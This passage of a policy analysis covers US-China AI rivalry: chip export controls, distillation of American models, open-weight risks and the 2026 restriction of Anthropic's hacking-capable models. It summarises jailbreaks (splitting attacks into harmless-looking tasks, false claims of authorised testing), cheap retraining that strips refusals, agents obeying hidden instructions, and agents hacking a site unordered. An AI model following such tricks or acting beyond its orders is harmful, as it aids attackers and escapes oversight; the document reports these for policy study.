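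Chinese officials call the revision routine and say it is not aimed at any particular country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the truce was fragile. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) also quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who cautioned that a control usually does not mean a ban.

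The list has given Beijing bargaining power before. In 2020 Beijing added the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses, so TikTok's Chinese owner could not sell the app with its algorithm to Americans without the government's approval.

China has copied parts of the American export-control system. Geopolitechs traces China's regulations on goods with both civilian and military uses to two American models, the foreign direct product rule and the rule on foreign goods that contain American parts. Under the Chinese version, the commerce ministry "may" require a licence, which gives officials more freedom to decide when to use it. China applied the same idea in its rare-earth controls of October 2025.

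The AI draft copies American controls less closely. Washington mainly controls chips, which China lacks, while Beijing proposes to control models and know-how, in which China is strong. The two governments also switched positions on controlling models. China proposed restrictions on its leading models, and a month later the American rule of November 2026 removed the Diffusion Rule's unused control on model weights.

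China's commerce ministry says one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. But the bans Global Times describes would protect state secrets, and companies would need no permission to sell access to a dangerous model through a programming interface, where criminals could use it as easily as anyone else. Licensing new open-source exports might do more to prevent misuse, because officials could in principle check a model for dangerous abilities before it left the country, though the published accounts don't mention plans to do so.

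### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, an American research group, measures the gap between American and Chinese models by combining the results of many tests into one score for each model. It uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch then counts the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it estimated that this delay had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

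CAISI found a similar gap in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show a lead and DeepSeek has a product to promote, but their estimates are only a few months apart. All these figures compare released models. American companies have kept some stronger models to themselves, so the gap in what each country can build may be larger.

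The gap did not grow steadily as the controls tightened. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming only four months after o1 first appeared. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Many commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's later work, however, suggests that limited access to advanced chips held it back. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In December, DeepSeek said in its V3.2 paper that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. DeepSeek's founder had said earlier that money had never been the company's problem and that the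 ban on advanced chips was.

Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, relies on computing power abroad. According to people who spoke to The Business Times in November 2026, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Releasing half as often would not necessarily put it twice as far behind, because each release might bring a bigger improvement. Moonshot also wants the rule changed, which gives it a reason to overstate the effect. But together with DeepSeek's experience, the forecast suggests that a lack of computing power now limits Chinese developers more than a lack of ideas or skilled people.

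Huawei cannot yet make up the shortage. Bloomberg reported that it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, three times BIS's highest estimate of its 2025 output. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of the processing power of an H100, so the plan was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, that is around a million chips, accumulated over several years. The estimate rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to investors and may be too high, but even half as many chips would exceed the H100 equivalent of Huawei's whole plan for 2026.

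The gap of seven or eight months therefore reflects China's progress under leaky controls. Nobody has observed how large the gap would be with no controls or with effective ones.

### Selling chips or withholding them

Supporters of chip sales to China expect three benefits. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, which keeps customers away from Huawei. Nvidia can spend the revenue on designing better chips. And a country that depends on American chips would be harmed if Washington cut off the supply.

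DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips shows that China still depends on American ones. But that dependence gives Washington leverage only if Beijing allows it to continue, and Beijing spent much of 2025 and 2026 steering companies away from the H20 and H200. ZTE's near-collapse in 2018 had shown Beijing how dangerous dependence on American suppliers could be. Sales on American terms would not have stopped China from supporting Huawei, though they might have slowed Huawei by taking some of its customers.

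The case for withholding chips is simpler. If computing power is what holds Chinese developers back, each chip helps them catch up. An H200 has about a quarter more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so selling China 200,000 of them would have added more computing power than Huawei could in 2025. The remote-access rule strengthens this argument, because Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will want H200s more. Withholding access also has a financial cost. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's data, puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Much of the loss falls on countries such as Malaysia, which Washington also wants as customers for American AI.

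On present evidence, denying China chips seems more likely than selling them to lengthen the American lead, but a longer lead may not make misuse less likely. Slowing Chinese progress would delay the day when anyone can download a model as capable as today's best American ones. It would not affect the models already on people's computers, and it might give Beijing another reason to refuse rules that Washington proposes.

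The administration could have asked for such rules in exchange for chips, as Mallaby suggested. Instead it used chips to bargain for magnets, revenue and a trade truce, and handled AI safety separately. This separation has kept disputes over chips from stopping the AI talks, but it also means that Washington has offered China nothing in return for accepting rules that would demand more of it. Another offer of H200s might not be worth much to Beijing, which turned down the first. Licences to rent Blackwell chips abroad would be worth more, and since November 2026 BIS has been able to grant or refuse them case by case.

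## Copied models, open weights and AI-assisted hacking

Chinese developers who are short of chips can also catch up by training their models on the outputs of American ones. American officials say this is theft, which is a complaint about the race, and that the copied models lack the originals' safeguards, which is a complaint about misuse. Arguments over open-weight models and AI-assisted hacking also mix concerns about competition and misuse, which makes it easy for Beijing to dismiss a real danger as an excuse for holding China back.

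### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions and throws out the poor answers. A training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's remaining answers more likely, word by word. The student also learns methods that it can apply to new problems. For example, if the teacher usually solves a programming problem by writing a test first, the student starts to do the same. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, so that the student learns to produce answers that score well.

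Distillation can be useful with only a few thousand examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs computing power and a good model to start from.

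AI companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from training competing models on its outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, as the R1 model was making DeepSeek famous. A year later, OpenAI told a House committee that the attempts were continuing through "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026).

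The same month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In June the company told two senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
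|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | about 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the first three, accounted for less than 1 percent of their exchanges. The Alibaba accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, no more than a busy programmer might need, so a single account would not have stood out.

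Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts. Large groups sent near-identical questions about the same few skills, and some shared payment methods and timing. Many used companies that resell access to Claude, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within a day.

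Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also had reasons to make the accusation, since these companies compete with it and it wanted to show that their progress did not discredit chip controls. But on 8 September 2026 three federal agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), made similar charges against the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.ai. They accused Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies also said that the $5.6 million often quoted as DeepSeek's training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Their charges may not be fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

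### How much copying explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core" of the six companies' development strategy, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

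Better evidence may come from what happens as copying gets harder. Anthropic began blocking users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning, and charging for some suspicious requests even when it returned nothing useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Six weeks later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of such defences, according to one person familiar with the matter. But Z.ai released a smaller model that month and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. Copying therefore seems to matter a good deal,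 but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

### The Chinese replies and the American measures

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September charges, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had told the Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports. They made no concrete commitments. Researchers at Fudan University see the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease over China's open-source models.

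American developers are also in a weak position to complain about unauthorised copying. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and news organisations are suing those developers over the data used to train their models. The industry is also divided over distillation. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking for narrow legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions.

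Washington has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum on the problem, a day after a House committee approved a bill to name distillers publicly and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table", as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October the government had listed nobody for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering bans on federal use of Chinese models, and one defence proposal would also cover models substantially derived from them. Another bill would have the government write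 guidance for companies on stopping distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### Lost revenue and lost safeguards

American companies lose customers to copied models even if the copies refuse every harmful request. Kratsios wrote that copies fall short of the originals but let foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on some tests "at a fraction of the cost".

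Kratsios said in his memorandum that distillers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. "Strip" is misleading, because the distilled model never had the original model's safeguards. Some of those safeguards are filters that remain on the American company's servers. Others are refusals that the company trained into the original model. The distilled model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and a distiller who asks only about programming collects none.

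Those habits also limit what a distiller can copy from the teacher model, since a model that won't explain how to make a pathogen produces no answers on that subject to train on. Programming skill is easier to copy, and it is useful for hacking.

A developer can teach a model trained on another model's answers to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek could have used the same method to teach them to avoid discussing biological weapons.

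By October Anthropic was claiming, more carefully, that companies had in practice released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. It gave the example of Zhipu (Z.ai), which it says copied American models' hacking abilities. This complaint concerns what a developer does before release, and it would apply equally to a model built without distillation. A misuse rule could therefore require safety tests for every powerful model and leave the argument about theft to the courts.

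Such tests would not prevent military use, because an army has no reason to train its own model to refuse military work. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

It is also hard to separate theft from misuse when regulating resellers. Criminals can hide in the same networks of false accounts as distillers, so requiring resellers to identify their customers would help both governments catch hackers. But it would also cut Chinese developers off from American models, so Beijing would have to give up an advantage in the race to support what looks like ordinary crime prevention.

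### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The hackers chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. Claude then examined each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and ranked the data it found by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made about four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it was helping a security company with authorised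 tests.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. It could do this only because the hackers were sending their requests to its servers. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have seen the requests.

Several security specialists doubted parts of the account. Anthropic had published no internet addresses or malicious files that other companies could use to find the same intruders or check who they were. It also did not explain how it calculated the share of work done by AI, and a simple count of actions would give little weight to the decisions people made. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,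 accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described, since the company had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own safeguards failed. The attribution to the Chinese state is harder to accept without published evidence.

### Can a pact on non-state hackers hold?

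The US and Chinese governments accuse each other of hacking. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

A pact against criminals and terrorists could still work, because it would not require either government to stop spying. Suppose both countries made their AI companies block hacking by anyone who could not prove they had permission to test a network. A Chinese intelligence agency could still run an open-weight model on its own machines, and an American agency could still get a special version from a contractor. The rule would make hacking harder for criminals, who have fewer alternatives, and have little effect on state hacking.

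State and non-state hackers are often hard to tell apart, which was also a problem for the 2015 agreement. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged members of APT41, a Chinese group that security companies had linked to spying for the state, with crimes for their own profit. A more recent case is QTFY. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) describes it as a maker of systems that help hackers hide their location and attack defence companies. If the US asked China to act against such a group, China might have to punish people who were useful to it. AI adds a new difficulty because agents can carry out attacks that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

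For these reasons, a pact on hacking would probably have to be narrower than one on biological weapons, which both countries have already renounced by treaty. It could cover attacks that neither state wants to justify, such as locking a hospital's computers for ransom, and require each government to investigate when the other sends evidence. A government that repeatedly failed to act would look unreliable, even if nobody could prove it had hired the attackers.

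### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could limit access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026 because it had not published the weights. If the US and China agreed on stricter safeguards next year, every open-weight model published before then would remain in use without those safeguards.

Refusals built into the weights offer little protection. In 2023 a group led by Simon Lermen retrained the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on a single processor for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. Anyone can repeat the retraining and share the resulting model.

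If Chinese developers remain seven or eight months behind and keep publishing their models' weights, a dangerous ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards could become available without those safeguards in less than a year. The delay may be longer for hacking. Axios reports that in July 2026 the British and American government testing offices jointly found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models.

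Developers can take some lasting precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has less to recover. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training a small model. The model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, though it could use the information when it was supplied in a question.

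Another precaution is to test how dangerous others could make a model before publishing it. That same month, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A misuse rule could require a test like this because it happens before anyone downloads the weights.

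OpenAI also justified the release by pointing out that existing open models, several of them Chinese, were almost as capable in biology. A Chinese company could use gpt-oss to justify its own release in the same way. Each release makes the next one look less harmful, so open models can become more capable step by step without any company appearing to take a large risk. A shared threshold would prevent this only if it were based on how dangerous a model is in itself, rather than how much more dangerous it is than what is already available.

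### Safety tests of Chinese and American models

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania randomly selected 50 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation from a standard set. They used an automatic method to reword the requests to try to trick a model, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Country | Weights | Harmful answers |
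|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | United States | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | United States | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | United States | Closed | 26% |

R1 came last, but Meta's Llama did almost as badly. The test used only one Chinese model and 50 requests, so it can't separate the effect of a model's country of origin from that of its developer's priorities.

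CAISI ran a larger comparison in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid hostile instructions in the material they had to read. DeepSeek's agents were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, and in the simulation some sent fraudulent emails or passed on the user's passwords.

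CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers, so the results did not include the filter that DeepSeek says it adds to its own service. The test fairly judged what a criminal could download, but was less fair to DeepSeek's service in China. CAISI is not a neutral tester, but the difference it found was very large, and independent testers can check it because the weights are public.

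Other assessments give a less one-sided picture. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested models from both countries and found none that crossed its red lines, although it could not rule out that most needed extra precautions in biology and chemistry. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded companies' safety practices and gave Meta and xAI about the same low marks as DeepSeek and Z.ai. All these tests are old for this field, and newer models may behave differently.

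### The case for open models

Supporters argue that open models help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending confidential code to a foreign company, and researchers can study how the models work inside. The argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a programmer may be able to repair a software flaw within hours of finding it, while a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best.

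Washington continued to encourage open models even as it accused Moonshot in July 2026, and Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" for its place in open innovation. Washington therefore objects to how some Chinese companies obtain abilities, but not to the publication of weights. That distinction is sensible for protecting American business but makes no difference to misuse, because a criminal can do as much harm with a model that its developer trained honestly.

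American companies increasingly choose the Chinese model Kimi because it is cheaper, so Beijing could suspect that a request to restrict open models was meant to remove a competitor as well as to reduce risk. Beijing would find the request harder to dismiss if it covered only models that failed an agreed test and if the same restrictions bound Meta and OpenAI.

### Chinese commitments and rules

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, simulate attacks on their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks and support safety research. The commitments resemble those Western companies had made, but set no level of danger at which a company must stop. Zhipu had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a plan for handling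 severe risks by February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

China's binding rules on misuse are stricter than America's in several ways. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent illegal content and report users who break the law. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. In one stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse, regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that cloned people's voices or faces without permission. In 2023, Chinese police arrested four people who had used ChatGPT to help write ransomware.

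But the 2023 rules exempt services that are not offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect a bank in Brazil from someone there who has downloaded a Chinese model. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, warns about AI-assisted weapons and about flaws that spread from open-source models, but it is only guidance.

Chinese regulators could expand their existing approval process to test whether models can help people build weapons or hack, and apply that process to weights that companies publish for foreigners. They would probably want Washington to do the same for American open models, but the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary testing.

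## Governments and AI companies: the Claude Mythos case

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a misuse rule, private companies would have to carry out most of it. A 2026 episode gives some idea of how well that might work in the United States. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, before any law required it to. Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, then let them return on terms it had agreed with Anthropic alone.

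### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos to find thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos could also write code to exploit many of the flaws, mostly without human help.

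Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a hash, a digital fingerprint that could later prove what it had found without helping anyone exploit the flaw.

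None of the named partners is Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese request for access. In its announcement, the company argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. Chinese law is another reason for caution, though Anthropic did not cite it. Since 2021, technology suppliers in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers have found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to state security. A Chinese member of Glasswing might therefore have passed new hacking methods to Chinese spies while fixing its own software. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but American companies have no similar general duty to report flaws.

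The exclusion harmed Chinese users less than it might seem, because a repair to Linux or a web browser reaches people everywhere. But it left out software used mainly in China. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

Glasswing worked much like a misuse rule, but it bound only Anthropic. The company expected others to have similar models before long, and it could not make them show the same restraint.

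### What companies give CAISI and what they get

American companies had been voluntarily letting the government test their models since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the office now known as CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements on 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement.

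A company that takes part gives CAISI access to a model before release. It may supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. Testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards, and the company can use the findings to improve its protections. CAISI has no power to stop a release, but it can keep testing the model afterward. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026).

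Companies that let the government test their models give up some secrecy and staff time. In return they get outside testers who may know about classified threats, and an office that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's main contact in the government for testing. Cooperation does not always prevent surprises from Washington. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its launch, even though Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments before the launch to test the model's safeguards by attacking them.

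The office is now called CAISSI, in line with Trump's order on "Super Intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the office's staff have been reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. This could matter in talks with China, because Beijing already has little reason to accept an American test showing that Chinese models are unsafe, and it will have less if the testers answer to the president's staff.

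### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed a reduced version of the testing order he had cancelled in May. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Some in the industry had wanted no more than 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

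The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises an arrangement in which intelligence and cyber-defence agencies lead while CAISI's parent body only advises. The NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws.

A week after the order, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to Just Security's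 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreigner access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all its customers to comply, because it could not quickly tell which were foreign.

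The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. In Lawfare's account, David Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic obviously wanted to play the problem down. But if its tests were right, the withdrawal did not keep that ability from anyone, since a criminal could get the same help from a Chinese model.

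The letter was also poorly designed as a rule against misuse, because it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, the company would have cut off a British hospital's security team while still giving access to an American criminal.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to restrict remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees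 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Which models came back

Accounts of the models' return differ, partly because the government dealt with them separately. Anthropic's statements and the Commerce Department's letters give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
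| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Approved for selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available again to selected organisations, but not to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public therefore regained access to Fable 5, the only version it had ever had. Mythos 5 stayed restricted after the export controls ended, and Anthropic continued to discuss with officials which other American and foreign partners should have it.

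To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

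The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that Lutnick's letter did not define when this would happen, and that other developers could not tell what the government would expect of them.

### Voluntary testing or licensing?

OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, at the government's request and after telling officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI complied but did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

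Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. He had argued earlier, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company may legally refuse a request, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reached much the same conclusion in June.

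Conner's description fits the events of that summer, though the public evidence of pressure is mainly one order and one request. An ordinary licensing system would also give companies more protection, because they could read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The administration finished its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By early November, officials had declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

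The legal position is also weak. The June executive order could not have created a permit system without a statute to support it, and Just Security expects courts to quickly block any attempt to run one. The Commerce Department could rely on export law, but Congress wrote that law mainly to keep technology from foreigners, not to decide whether a product is safe for Americans.

This uncertainty would complicate any agreement with China. Washington cannot easily ask Beijing to match a testing standard that Washington will not publish. If a court struck down the US government's method of restricting models, the United States might also be unable to keep its commitments.

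The withdrawal may have helped Chinese competitors. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted the order as a warning to customers not to build their future on American AI, and War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese suppliers. None of these sources shows that many customers switched because of an interruption of less than three weeks. Still, a foreign company choosing a supplier now has to consider that Washington could cut off a closed model overnight. Published criteria would reduce that worry without making the tests easier to pass.

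### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over who decides what its models may do. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

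Pentagon officials said they did not plan to use Claude in either way, but they objected to letting a private company limit what the armed forces could lawfully do. Anthropic argued that existing law did not yet account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, such as combining purchased data about millions of people, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

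On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work almost immediately. It accepted the wording about lawful use, but said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If that is accurate, the Pentagon would accept similar limits in a different form, and part of the quarrel was about Anthropic itself.

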